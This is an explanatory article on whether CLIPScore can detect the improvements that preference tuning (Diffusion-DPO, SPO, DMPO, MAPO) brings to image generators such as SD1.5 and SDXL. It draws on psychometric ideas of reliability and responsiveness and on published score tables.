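# Can image-text agreement scores detect the gains from preference tuning of image generators?

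## What image-text scores compute and what preference tuning changes

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The most studied generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps until an image remains. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned web images, which produces the base model. Many then train it further on human choices between images, so that people will like its output more. This second stage is preference tuning, which *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) described in late 2026 as a standard approach.

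Developers can check whether the tuning worked by showing people the images again, which is slow and costs money, or by computing an automatic score. CLIPScore, one of the most familiar of these scores, estimates how well an image fits its prompt. Whether such a score can detect the improvement depends on how it is calculated and on what tuning changes in the images.

### From a picture and a sentence to a cosine

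CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks from OpenAI. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be thought of as a point or an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N image-caption pairs with every caption in the batch. Of these N × N pairings, N are genuine. Training moves the embeddings of genuine pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Each batch had 32,768 genuine pairs, which gave more than a billion mismatched ones.

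Matching captions to images is an easier task than describing a picture. Radford and colleagues first trained a system to predict the words of each caption, but gave it up because it learned too slowly. Predicting only which whole caption belongs to which image took much less compute. But this objective doesn't require the embedding to hold every detail of the caption, only enough to tell the right caption from the others in the batch.

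The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When both arrows have length one, the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, in three dimensions, a prompt at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an image at (0.5, 0, 0.866) have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.866 = 0.30. CLIP uses the same calculation on longer lists, with 512 numbers each in the ViT-B/32 version.

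Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, made this cosine into an evaluation metric. With **c** for the text embedding and **v** for the image embedding, their formula is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

The max replaces any negative cosine with zero, though Hessel and colleagues never observed one. The values they saw ranged from about 0 to about 0.4, and they chose the factor 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1. A system's score is the average over all its image-text pairs.

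People who evaluate image generators usually drop the 2.5 and report 100 times the cosine. The toy image above therefore scores 0.75 by the original formula and 30 by the common one. Some authors report the cosine itself, which for this image is 0.30. From here on, a CLIPScore of 30 means a cosine of 0.30.

Even on the same scale, two CLIPScores are comparable only if they come from the same encoders. CLIP has many trained versions (checkpoints) of different sizes, each with its own typical range of cosines. Hessel and colleagues warn that their rescaling suits only ViT-B/32 and that larger versions could have a different distribution of cosines. If one generator scores 32 with one checkpoint and another scores 30 with a different checkpoint, a reader can't tell from those scores which generator did better.

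CLIP's standard text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software that computes the score commonly cuts off the rest of the prompt. For a 150-token prompt, the score would then not measure whether the image matches the second half.

The useful length may be shorter still. For *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 200 similar pictures of city scenes with long captions, gave CLIP more and more of each caption, and counted how often it matched caption and picture correctly. Beyond 20 tokens, the extra text hardly helped. They attribute this to CLIP's training data, in which most captions are short, so the later positions got little training. Finding the right picture among 200 is a different task from scoring a generated one, and 20 tokens is not a hard cut-off, but the result suggests that CLIP scores may miss details late in a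 long prompt. Their own variant accepts up to 248 tokens, as *β-CLIP* (2025) notes, but it is a different checkpoint, so its cosines differ from the original CLIP's.

### What the score was validated on

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to grade machine-written captions of photographs. The established metrics compared each caption with several that people had written. CLIPScore needed no human captions, and on literal descriptions it did better than the metrics that used them. In one test, raters had graded 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (no errors). CLIPScore's rank correlation with these grades was 0.512, against 0.501 for the best earlier metric.

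On Pascal-50S, a set of caption pairs, CLIPScore was much better at detecting a caption that didn't fit the picture than at choosing between two that did. When one of two human-written captions belonged to a different picture, CLIPScore picked the same caption as the human majority 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, that fell to 56.5%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

CLIPScore also did not reliably track how engaging people found a caption. One test set paired plain descriptions with captions written in the voice of a personality, such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found the personality captions more engaging in 65% of comparisons, while CLIPScore ranked the plain description higher in 80%. When both captions were non-literal, it predicted the more engaging one 57% of the time, the same as a rule based only on length. This is not a flaw in a measure of literal fit,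 but it shows, before anyone had applied the score to preference tuning, that the caption that fits an image better can be the less appealing one, and that CLIPScore favors fit.

Most of the pictures in these tests were photographs. Hessel and colleagues also tried clip art and images from Twitter, but no test set consisted of output from a text-to-image generator. Evaluating a generator reverses the original task, because the text stays fixed while the images vary, and generated images can go wrong in ways that photographs cannot. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) raised this concern in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, pointing to generated people with awkward combinations of limbs. The 2021 results give good reason to trust CLIPScore on whether a caption describes a photograph, but they are at best indirect evidence that it works for generated images.

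### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning uses pairs of images made from the same prompt, with a record of which one someone preferred. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that appears most often in this literature, through a web application. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie, without having to give a reason. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again.

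To learn from such choices one needs a link between a choice and a number. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each image x has a hidden score r(c, x) for the prompt c, and that the chance of a person preferring image A to image B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(c, A) − r(c, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If images A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 0.5. It rises to about 0.73 if A leads by one point and about 0.88 if A leads by two. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged.

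The first goes through a preference model, a network trained to produce r. Developers fit it to the recorded choices, so that preferred images tend to get the higher score, and then use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, give the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty:

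maximise E[r(c, x)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

Here p_θ is the model being trained and p_ref is a reference model, typically the base model. KL measures how far p_θ has drifted from p_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is meant to stop the generator from producing strange images that happen to score well.

The reward applies to a finished image, but the generator works in many small steps. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution: treating each denoising step as a decision in a sequence and making the decisions that led to well-rewarded images more likely. Recent methods do this with groups of images. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the model generates several images for one prompt, and each image is scored by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the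 group's average. Training then favours the images above the average over those below it. If all the images in a group earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal. Tuning can therefore improve only qualities that vary between images of the same prompt and affect the reward.

The second route, direct preference optimisation or DPO, skips the preference model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the tuned model's probability for an image is proportional to p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(c, x) / β). Solving for the reward gives

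r(c, x) = β · log(p_θ(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)) + β · log Z(c).

The term Z(c) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the scores of two images with the same prompt. That difference goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the generator can learn directly from the choices.

The remaining obstacle for diffusion models is that computing the probability of a finished image is infeasible, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes a quantity that can be computed. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting loss. Training adds noise to both images in a pair, and the tuned model and the reference model each predict that noise. An image's implicit reward is the reference model's squared error minus the tuned model's. The loss falls as the chosen image's reward rises relative to the rejected image's.

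Neither route has a separate term for how well the image matches the prompt. The prompt is present as the condition c, but the labels record only which image somebody picked. Tuning will therefore favour whatever led people to pick an image, whether that was the correct number of dogs or the lighting.

### What the preference models are trained on

The preference models PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are often used both as rewards in tuning and as scores for judging the result. PickScore comes from Kirstain and colleagues. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) introduced HPSv2 in *Human Preference Score v2*, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced ImageReward in *ImageReward*.

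| Preference model | Starting network | Human choices | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP-H, a large CLIP model | 583,747 training examples on 37,523 prompts | 4,375 users of the web application, mostly judging images for prompts of their own |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices over 433,760 images, of which 645,090 for training | Hired annotators without special training in art |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-text network | 136,892 compared pairs on 8,878 prompts | Annotators trained on written criteria |

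PickScore, like CLIPScore, takes the dot product of a text embedding and an image embedding and scales it by a constant. HPSv2 is also a CLIP model that was trained further. A gap between CLIPScore and either of these scores therefore comes from the training data, not the formula. CLIPScore's model was trained on captions, while the other two were further trained on choices between images.

The new data changed how the model ranks images. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that where PickScore and the original CLIP-H disagreed, PickScore often ranked the more attractive image higher, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt. A generator tuned against such a reward could, in principle, produce images that people like more but that match the prompt less accurately.

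### Two meanings of "alignment"

The literature uses "alignment" in two senses, sometimes on the same page. Xu and colleagues name "aligning models with human preference" as the general challenge, then list the ways generators fall short of it. The first is "text-image alignment", meaning errors in the number, attributes or relations of objects. Distorted bodies, unattractive style and harmful content are listed separately, so text-image alignment is one part of alignment with human preference.

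CLIPScore is meant to measure prompt agreement, the degree to which an image shows what its prompt describes. Preference tuning is meant to produce a preference gain, a rise in how often people choose a model's images over those of its base model, for whatever reason.

Human preference and prompt agreement overlap. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) attributes part of human preference to better prompt agreement, and gives examples in which people chose the more faithful of two good images. In one, the winning picture shows two androids holding hands, while the losing picture shows them only standing together. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that agreement can decide a choice, but not how often it does.

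Some user studies now ask about visual appeal and agreement with the text separately. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a study in which six participants chose the best image overall, the most appealing image and the one that matched its text most closely. Against three rival versions of the same generator, the new method won 72% of the votes for best overall, 63% for appeal and 67% for text match. The method seems to have improved both appeal and agreement with the text, but a study with six people and 50 prompts is too small to show how much each contributed to the overall preference.

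Asking participants only one question doesn't establish whether they prefer the tuned images for matching the prompt better or for having fewer visual flaws. Wu, Sun and colleagues tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had five people compare it with the original on 100 prompts. The majority preferred the tuned model on 72 of them. Participants were told to judge how well each image satisfied the intention of the prompt's writer, but the improvement was greatest where the original image had obvious artefacts. Their judgments could have covered more than agreement with the prompt's text, since someone who asks for a portrait of a princess presumably intends her to have two arms even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

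### A case where the score ought to stay flat

One tuning method separates the two qualities almost by design. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to make images more beautiful using ordinary preference data, which mix opinions about layout with opinions about looks. The paper illustrates this mixing with two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has the animals correctly arranged, but the cat's leg melts into the dog's body. Its details are also poorer than those of the rejected image, so a model that learns from this pair learns to prefer the worse details.

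Their remedy, called SPO, compares images that barely differ. At a given denoising step, the generator produces several candidates from the same half-finished picture. A preference model, which is PickScore further trained to handle noisy images, picks the best and the worst, and the generator learns from that pair. Because the candidates share a starting point, they have nearly the same layout and differ mostly in texture, fine detail and small flaws. Comparing them therefore gives little information about whether there is a cat or whether it is above the dog, because these are largely the same in every candidate.

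SPO's results fit its design. Liang and colleagues applied it to SDXL, a widely used open generator, and the average score from an aesthetic predictor rose from 5.950 to 6.364. The predictor receives only the image, so better agreement with the prompt cannot in itself explain the rise. Liang and colleagues say that SPO does not sacrifice agreement compared with the base model, but they list its "limited help" in improving agreement as a limitation. The aesthetic score is also automatic and cannot replace human votes, but if people do prefer these images, it is mainly for their looks.

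If CLIPScore does not change after SPO, it is still working correctly, because it measures prompt agreement, which stayed about the same.

An unchanged CLIPScore would mean something else after a different kind of tuning. Hu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a reward from GenEval, which automatically checks whether the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt appear in the image. When a model improves on those checks and its CLIPScore does not change, the score has probably missed a real improvement in agreement. Most preference tuning lies between these two cases because it uses choices like those in Pick-a-Pic, where some people picked the more faithful image and others the prettier one, and the dataset does not record their reasons.

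## What it means for a measure to be sensitive to change

If a developer tunes an image generator and its CLIPScore stays flat, the tuning may have done nothing, or CLIPScore may be unable to detect what it did. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient gets the same total on a pain questionnaire before and after treatment. Medical researchers have argued since the 1980s about how to tell these two cases apart. Many of their tools come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things like pain, ability or mood, and those tools apply to image generators with little change.

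### Noise, and the smallest difference that clears it

Classical test theory treats every observed score as a true score plus an error. When CLIPScore is used to evaluate an image generator, the error comes from the generator, which produces a different image on each run. CLIPScore itself always gives the same score for the same prompt and image. If we treat a prompt as the equivalent of a patient, its true score is the average score over all the images the generator could make for it. The error is the difference between that average and the score of the one image that was generated.

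Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Researchers often estimate it by measuring everything twice and correlating the results. The invented example below shows CLIPScores for five prompts. The base model draws two images for each prompt, and its tuned version draws one.

| Prompt | Base, first image | Base, second image | Tuned | Change, first image to tuned |
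|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | +3 |
| 2 | 28 | 26 | 27 | −1 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 31 | +1 |
| 4 | 32 | 34 | 35 | +3 |
| 5 | 34 | 32 | 33 | −1 |
| Mean | 30 | 30 | 31 | +1 |

Both base columns have a standard deviation (SD) of 3.16, and they correlate at 0.80. So 80% of the variance reflects differences between prompts and 20% is noise. A formula in de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, turns that share back into score points, as the standard error of measurement (SEM):

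SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 3.16 × √0.20 = 1.41.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of single images land within 1.41 points of their prompt's true score. The smallest detectable difference for one case follows from this:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √2 × SEM = 3.92.

The 1.96 covers the middle 95% of a normal distribution, and the √2 accounts for the separate errors in the "before" and "after" scores. Prompt 1's score rose three points after tuning, but two images from an untuned model could easily differ by that much.

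Averaging over n cases divides the smallest detectable difference by √n, which gives 1.75 for five prompts. The mean gain of 1 is below that threshold, even though the true gain in the example is exactly one point for every prompt (the tuned column is the second base column plus one). With 16 prompts the threshold drops to 0.98, but about half of all such experiments would still miss the gain, because the observed mean falls below the true mean half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gain requires about 32 prompts.

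With real questionnaires, too, a change has to be larger to be detectable in one person than in the mean of a group. *Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire* reports on an injury score for distance runners that goes from 0 to 100. One runner's score had to change by 35.06 points to be distinguishable from noise, while a change of 4.45 was enough for the mean of 62 runners. But the mean score of those 62 fell by 7.68, even though they had rated their limitations as unchanged. Either they had improved despite their ratings, or their answers had drifted for some other reason. Including more runners would not have removed a drift, because averaging cancels only errors that differ at random from case to case.

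Which errors cancel also depends on what an evaluator varies. Generalizability theory splits the classical model's single error term into separate sources, called facets. *Medical education assessment* (Tavakol and Brennan, 2013) gives the example of a medical student's mark, which depends on the examiner, the actor playing the patient and the case. A first study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a second uses those estimates to determine how many examiners or cases an exam needs.

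For a comparison of two generators on the same prompts, the facets are the prompts and the images drawn for each prompt. Suppose tuning helps some prompts more than others, and call the resulting variance V₁. Call the variance between images of one prompt V₂. Then

variance of the difference between means = 2 × (V₁ / prompts + V₂ / (prompts × images per prompt)).

If V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 2 (the square of the 1.41 above), 400 images per model give a variance of 0.030 with four images for each of 100 prompts, and 0.015 with one image for each of 400 prompts. The second design has lower variance because adding prompts reduces both terms, while adding images for the same prompts reduces only one.

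Tavakol and Brennan also separate relative error, which matters for ranking, from absolute error, which matters for the score itself and includes how hard the questions were. Only relative error matters when someone compares two models on the same prompts, but absolute error also matters when they compare a new CLIPScore with a published one from different prompts.

### How big a change is, and whether anyone would notice

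Two ratios express a change without units. The effect size divides the mean change by the standard deviation at baseline, which here gives 1 / 3.16 = 0.32. The standardised response mean (SRM) divides the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes, which gives 1 / 2 = 0.50. The SRM is larger here because a prompt that scores low before tuning tends to score low afterwards, and subtracting one score from the other removes these stable differences between prompts. Multiplying the SRM by √n, where n is the number of prompts, gives the t statistic of a paired test, so an SRM of 0.50 yields a t of 1.1 with five prompts and 5 with a hundred.

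These numbers don't measure whether the change matters to anyone. To judge that, de Vet and colleagues recommend an anchor, an outside criterion that defines what counts as important. In one common method, researchers ask patients whether they feel better and take the mean score change of those who report a minimal but important improvement. Researchers could similarly show people base and tuned images from a generator and ask whether the tuned image's match to the text is the same, slightly better or much better. If CLIPScore rose by 0.5 on average where people answered "slightly better", 0.5 would be the smallest important difference. The invented metric above would need 62 prompts to detect a change that small.

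Researchers have looked for a rule that identifies important changes without an anchor. One review of 38 studies found that important changes clustered near half a standard deviation, and several groups proposed one SEM. The two rules coincide when reliability is 0.75. De Vet and colleagues argue that both are closer to the change people can detect than to the change they care about. They cite one set of studies in which the important change was about 1 SEM and another in which it was 2.3 to 2.6 SEM, partly because the second set counted only larger improvements as important. The important change also varied with patients' starting scores. An evaluator of image generators therefore can't simply adopt a constant from medicine.

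A change can be detectable without being important, and the reverse is also possible. *Score interpretation thresholds*, a paper on a questionnaire for thyroid cancer patients, describes detectable changes that are irrelevant to patients, and changes that patients would find important but that are too small to distinguish from noise. With 100,000 images, almost any difference in CLIPScore is detectable, even if nobody could see it in the images.

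The choice of anchor matters as much as the arithmetic. De Vet and colleagues give the example of asthma patients who care far more about breathlessness than about mood. If researchers ask them only about their overall health, a small change in breathlessness will shift their answers, but only a large change in mood will. A preference vote is also an overall judgment, so it is a poor anchor for prompt agreement.

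### Why a large effect does not prove a responsive measure

The COSMIN group, which sets standards for health questionnaires, defines responsiveness as the validity of change scores, meaning the ability to detect change in the thing the instrument is supposed to measure. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, report this definition as the consensus of a 43-member expert panel. On this view, a large SRM is not enough to call a measure responsive, because the effect size, the SRM and the paired t-test describe how much a treatment changed the scores, not how good the instrument is.

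Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, objected that this would discard a method used in more than a thousand articles. He argued that when the same patients fill in two questionnaires at the same times, they have had the same treatment, so any difference between the SRMs must come from the questionnaires.

Members of the COSMIN group replied alongside his article that an effect size of zero means either that the treatment had no effect or that the measure is unresponsive, and that one study cannot use the same number to answer both questions. A larger effect is also not always better. They imagine a treatment with a moderate true effect and three instruments that show effects of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15. The instrument that shows 0.40 is the most accurate, and the one that shows 0.80 may be registering change in people who have not changed.

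The reply seems right for image generators, where Angst's comparison has a further weakness because it assumes that both instruments measure the same thing. If PickScore rises more than CLIPScore after tuning, PickScore may be more responsive, or the images may simply have become prettier.

Evidence of sensitivity to change would come from a set of tuned models whose prompt agreement people have judged separately. Suppose judges see an improvement in five of ten models and none in the other five. That makes 25 pairs of one improved and one unimproved model. If the improved model has the larger gain in score in 20 of them, the measure's area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 20/25 = 0.80. Guessing would give 0.50. Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee (2024), in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, rate responsiveness as sufficient if the AUC is at least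 0.70 or if the results match at least 75% of the hypotheses that researchers wrote down beforehand. They separately require the smallest detectable difference to be below the smallest important one. *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), by Terwee and colleagues, had treated that comparison as a test of responsiveness itself. The two are better kept separate, because a score can be very precise while measuring something other than prompt agreement.

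### Correlation with human ratings is a different property

Developers of image metrics usually support them by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings over many images. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, note that all four metrics they examined, including CLIPScore, could be called valid by this standard. They argue that a metric must also respond to both the text and the image and not depend on shortcuts, and they found that none of the four met every requirement. A metric's correlation with human ratings can be high or low almost regardless of whether the metric would detect a particular tuning gain, as two invented metrics show.

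Suppose people rate image-text agreement out of 8. An image earns 6 points if the main subject is there and 2 points if a sign in the background carries the right word. The base model gets the subject right half the time and, independently, the sign right half the time, so its mean rating is 4. Metric A checks only for the subject. Because the subject accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in the ratings, metric A correlates with them at 0.95. Tuning then makes every sign correct but leaves subject accuracy the same. The mean rating rises from 4 to 5, but metric A's expected score does not change, so even a million images would not reveal the gain.

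Metric B is the human rating plus a large random error with a standard deviation of 15.5. Its correlation with the ratings is only 0.20, so it is nearly useless for judging a single image. But its errors average out over many images. With one image from each model for 10,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 0.22, so a true gain of 1 is more than four standard errors above zero. Metric B would therefore detect the improvement that metric A cannot. This holds only if metric B's errors are unrelated to tuning. If they depended on brightness, for example, and tuning made images brighter, the mean would shift for that reason too.

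*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on metrics for generated text, measures sensitivity and stability separately, in addition to correlation with human ratings. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened outputs that score lower than the originals. Stability is 1 minus the average absolute change in score when an edit should leave quality the same. Both are needed, since a metric that fell after every edit would have perfect sensitivity. However, a metric that detects damage may not detect the gains from tuning, because a metric near the top of its range can drop when an output gets worse but have no room to rise when one improves.

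### The reliability paradox

Psychologists have found that reliability, meaning here that a score orders prompts or images the same way every time, can mislead as a test of a measure, just as correlation over images can. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, had students do seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, people see a large letter made of small letters and typically recognise the large one faster. This effect was robust, and its average was similar in both sessions. Yet the estimated reliability of each person's effect was zero, so the students' ranking in the first session didn't help predict their ranking in the second.

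This follows from the reliability formula. If everyone shows nearly the same effect, there is little true variance, so even modest noise makes up most of the observed variance. The same uniformity makes the average effect easy to detect, and Hedge and colleagues suggest that experimenters came to favour these tasks because of it.

The five-prompt example illustrates the paradox. Tuning raises every prompt's true score by one point, so the true changes don't vary and the measured changes have a reliability of zero. The measured changes have a standard deviation of 2, all of it noise, but the average gain would still be clear with a hundred prompts.

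*Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) explains why reliability and power do not determine each other. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while the power to detect a mean change depends on their sum. Changes with a true variance of 3 and an error variance of 1 have a reliability of 0.75. If the two variances are swapped, reliability falls to 0.25, but a test of the mean has the same power because the total is still 4.

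Noise is still harmful. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability shrinks the differences researchers observe between groups, and objects to papers that treat it as a problem only for comparing individuals. This is compatible with Krajcsi's point. Differences are harder to detect when reliability is low because extra noise raises the total variance, but easier to detect when it is low because the cases are alike.

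A highly reliable measure can still be poor at detecting change. In *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults*, Schambra, Ogden and colleagues (2015) tested measures taken with magnetic stimulation of the brain on 62 healthy people and stroke patients. Several measures distinguished consistently between people because the differences between them were large relative to the measurement error. But for every measure, one person's result had to change a lot to exceed that error. Similarly, a score might rank twenty generators of very unequal quality identically every time and still be too imprecise to compare one of them with its own tuned version.

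### From a flat score to "agreement did not improve"

The argument from a flat score runs backwards from a missing effect. If prompt agreement had improved enough to matter, the score would have risen. It did not rise, so agreement did not improve enough to matter. The logic is valid, but the "if" sentence holds only under four conditions:

1. The evaluation used enough images for the smallest detectable difference to lie below the smallest important difference.
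2. The score had room to rise. The base model was not already near the top of what the metric or the prompt set can register.
3. The score responds to the kind of error that tuning fixed.
4. Changes in the score agree with human judgments of prompt agreement, so that nothing else about the tuned images pushed it down and hid a gain.

A developer can use the formulas above to check how many images are needed before generating any. Many skip this step and report that a difference was not statistically significant. Schambra and colleagues criticise this in their own field because it treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. A confidence interval is more useful. A change of 0.1 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 excludes an important difference of 0.5, while the same change with an interval from −1 to 1.2 does not.

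Using more images does not make the other conditions easier to meet. Metric A did not respond to signs, so it would have failed at any sample size. A score can also stay the same because two changes cancel out, for example when better counting adds half a point and an unusual new style subtracts half a point.

The more confident someone is that these conditions hold, the more a flat score should lower their estimate that tuning improved agreement. Suppose a developer initially thinks tuning was equally likely to improve agreement or leave it unchanged. When all four conditions hold, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a flat score lowers the probability of an improvement from 50% to 17%. If there is only an even chance that the metric responds to the relevant error, the probability falls to 38%. If the metric certainly does not respond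 to that error, the probability stays at 50%.

### From a rising score to "agreement improved"

A rise needs a different set of conditions. Room at the top no longer matters, because the score evidently had some. Nor does it matter much that the metric ignores certain errors, since an improvement in the ones it does register is still an improvement. If metric A goes up, more subjects are appearing in the pictures, whatever has happened to the signs. What the inference needs instead is this:

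1. The rise exceeds the smallest detectable difference, and the developer did not pick the model because of that score.
2. Both models faced the same prompts, and the same version of the metric scored them.
3. Nothing except better prompt agreement would have raised the score by this much.
4. The rise is at least as large as the smallest important difference, as people judging prompt agreement would set it.

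A developer who saves twenty versions of a model during training and reports the one with the highest CLIPScore will tend to find a rise even if all twenty are equally good, because the highest of twenty noisy scores is usually above average. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh prompts and images removes this bias.

Excluding other causes of a change in score is the hardest part, and precision does not help. In the COSMIN group's example, the instrument that showed an effect of 0.80 could be perfectly repeatable and still overstate what the treatment did. With image generators, this risk is greatest when the tuning reward is CLIPScore or a similar score, because tuning can raise the score without improving the match to the prompt. People who judge the match without seeing the scores can check whether it improved.

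## How much the scores move when a model is preference-tuned

Preference tuning usually raises CLIPScore, but it tends to raise the scores from preference models more. When researchers tuned SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, the tuned model's image had the higher CLIPScore in about 61% of pairs, and the higher PickScore or HPSv2 in about 73%. This difference would mean that CLIPScore is less sensitive only if all three scores measured the same improvement, which there are reasons to doubt.

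### Two studies with several scores for each model

Kang and colleagues and Li and colleagues published unusually complete results in 2025. Each group proposed a new tuning method and compared it with older ones on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and SDXL. Li and colleagues also used a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M). Both groups trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 850,000 usable pairs for 59,000 prompts, and computed the same five scores: CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor.

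Kang and colleagues used three sets of test prompts. They ran the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts with five random seeds each, for 2,500 images per model, and did the same with 400 prompts from HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. They also used PartiPrompts, which has about 1,600 prompts, many of them deliberately difficult. The seed fixes the noise from which an image starts. The tuned and base models used the same seeds, so each tuned image can be paired with a base image that started from identical noise. The win rate is the share of these pairs in which the tuned image scores higher.

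These are their results for SDXL before and after Diffusion-DPO, on the Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| Score | Base model | After tuning | Change | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 36.36 | 37.53 | +1.17 | 60.7% |
| PickScore | 22.27 | 22.72 | +0.45 | 72.6% |
| HPSv2 | 28.12 | 28.72 | +0.60 | 73.3% |
| ImageReward | 0.72 | 0.95 | +0.23 | 68.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.04 | 6.03 | −0.01 | 50.9% |

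CLIPScore gained the most points of the five scores, but point gains can't be compared because each score has its own scale. Measured by win rate, which is comparable across scores, CLIPScore moved less than any of the three preference models.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A win rate can also give an estimate of the standardised response mean (SRM), the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Suppose the changes from base image to tuned image follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of changes above zero is then Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and m/s is the SRM. Reversing the function gives

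SRM = Φ⁻¹(win rate).

Neither group published standardized response means (SRMs), so the values in brackets below are estimated from their win rates as Φ⁻¹(win rate), which assumes normality. For CLIPScore, Φ⁻¹(0.607) = 0.27. The same formula gives 0.60 for PickScore and 0.62 for HPSv2. All rows are for Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Study | Generator and method | Mean CLIPScore change | CLIPScore wins | PickScore wins | HPSv2 wins |
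|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | +1.25 | 61.0% (0.28) | 80.4% (0.86) | 72.0% (0.58) |
| Kang and colleagues | SD1.5, their method | +1.83 | 64.6% (0.37) | 90.0% (1.28) | 83.8% (0.99) |
| Kang and colleagues | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | +1.17 | 60.7% (0.27) | 72.6% (0.60) | 73.3% (0.62) |
| Kang and colleagues | SDXL, their method | +1.42 | 61.7% (0.30) | 77.2% (0.74) | 82.7% (0.94) |
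| Kang and colleagues | SDXL, MAPO | +0.08 | 49.6% (−0.01) | 54.3% (0.11) | 66.2% (0.42) |
| Li and colleagues | SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | +0.83 | 61.2% (0.28) | 73.2% (0.62) | 70.0% (0.52) |
| Li and colleagues | SD1.5, DMPO (their method) | +1.99 | 65.6% (0.40) | 82.4% (0.93) | 84.8% (1.03) |

Excluding MAPO, CLIPScore's SRM is 0.27 to 0.40, or 30% to 45% of PickScore's in the same row. For SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, it would take about five times as many prompts with CLIPScore as with PickScore to reach the same t statistic. An average CLIPScore gain of 1.17 and an SRM of 0.27 mean that the changes have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so on many prompts the tuned model's image scores several points lower than the untuned model's.

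The two new methods change different parts of the training. Kang and colleagues let the reference model follow the model being trained, within a set limit, instead of keeping it frozen. They also give more weight to the early denoising steps, which settle the picture's layout. DMPO, from Li and colleagues, changes the objective. They argue that Diffusion-DPO spreads a generator's output over everything people somewhat liked, while DMPO pushes it towards the kind of image people liked most. In the table, both methods beat Diffusion-DPO on all three scores.

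### Tuned models whose CLIPScore hardly moved

MAPO, a method that tunes without a reference model, is the clearest example of CLIPScore barely changing. On SDXL, its CLIPScore win rates were between 47% and 50% in the first study and between 50% and 52% in the second. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports a median CLIPScore of 38.17 for MAPO on HPDv2 prompts, slightly below the base model's 38.36.

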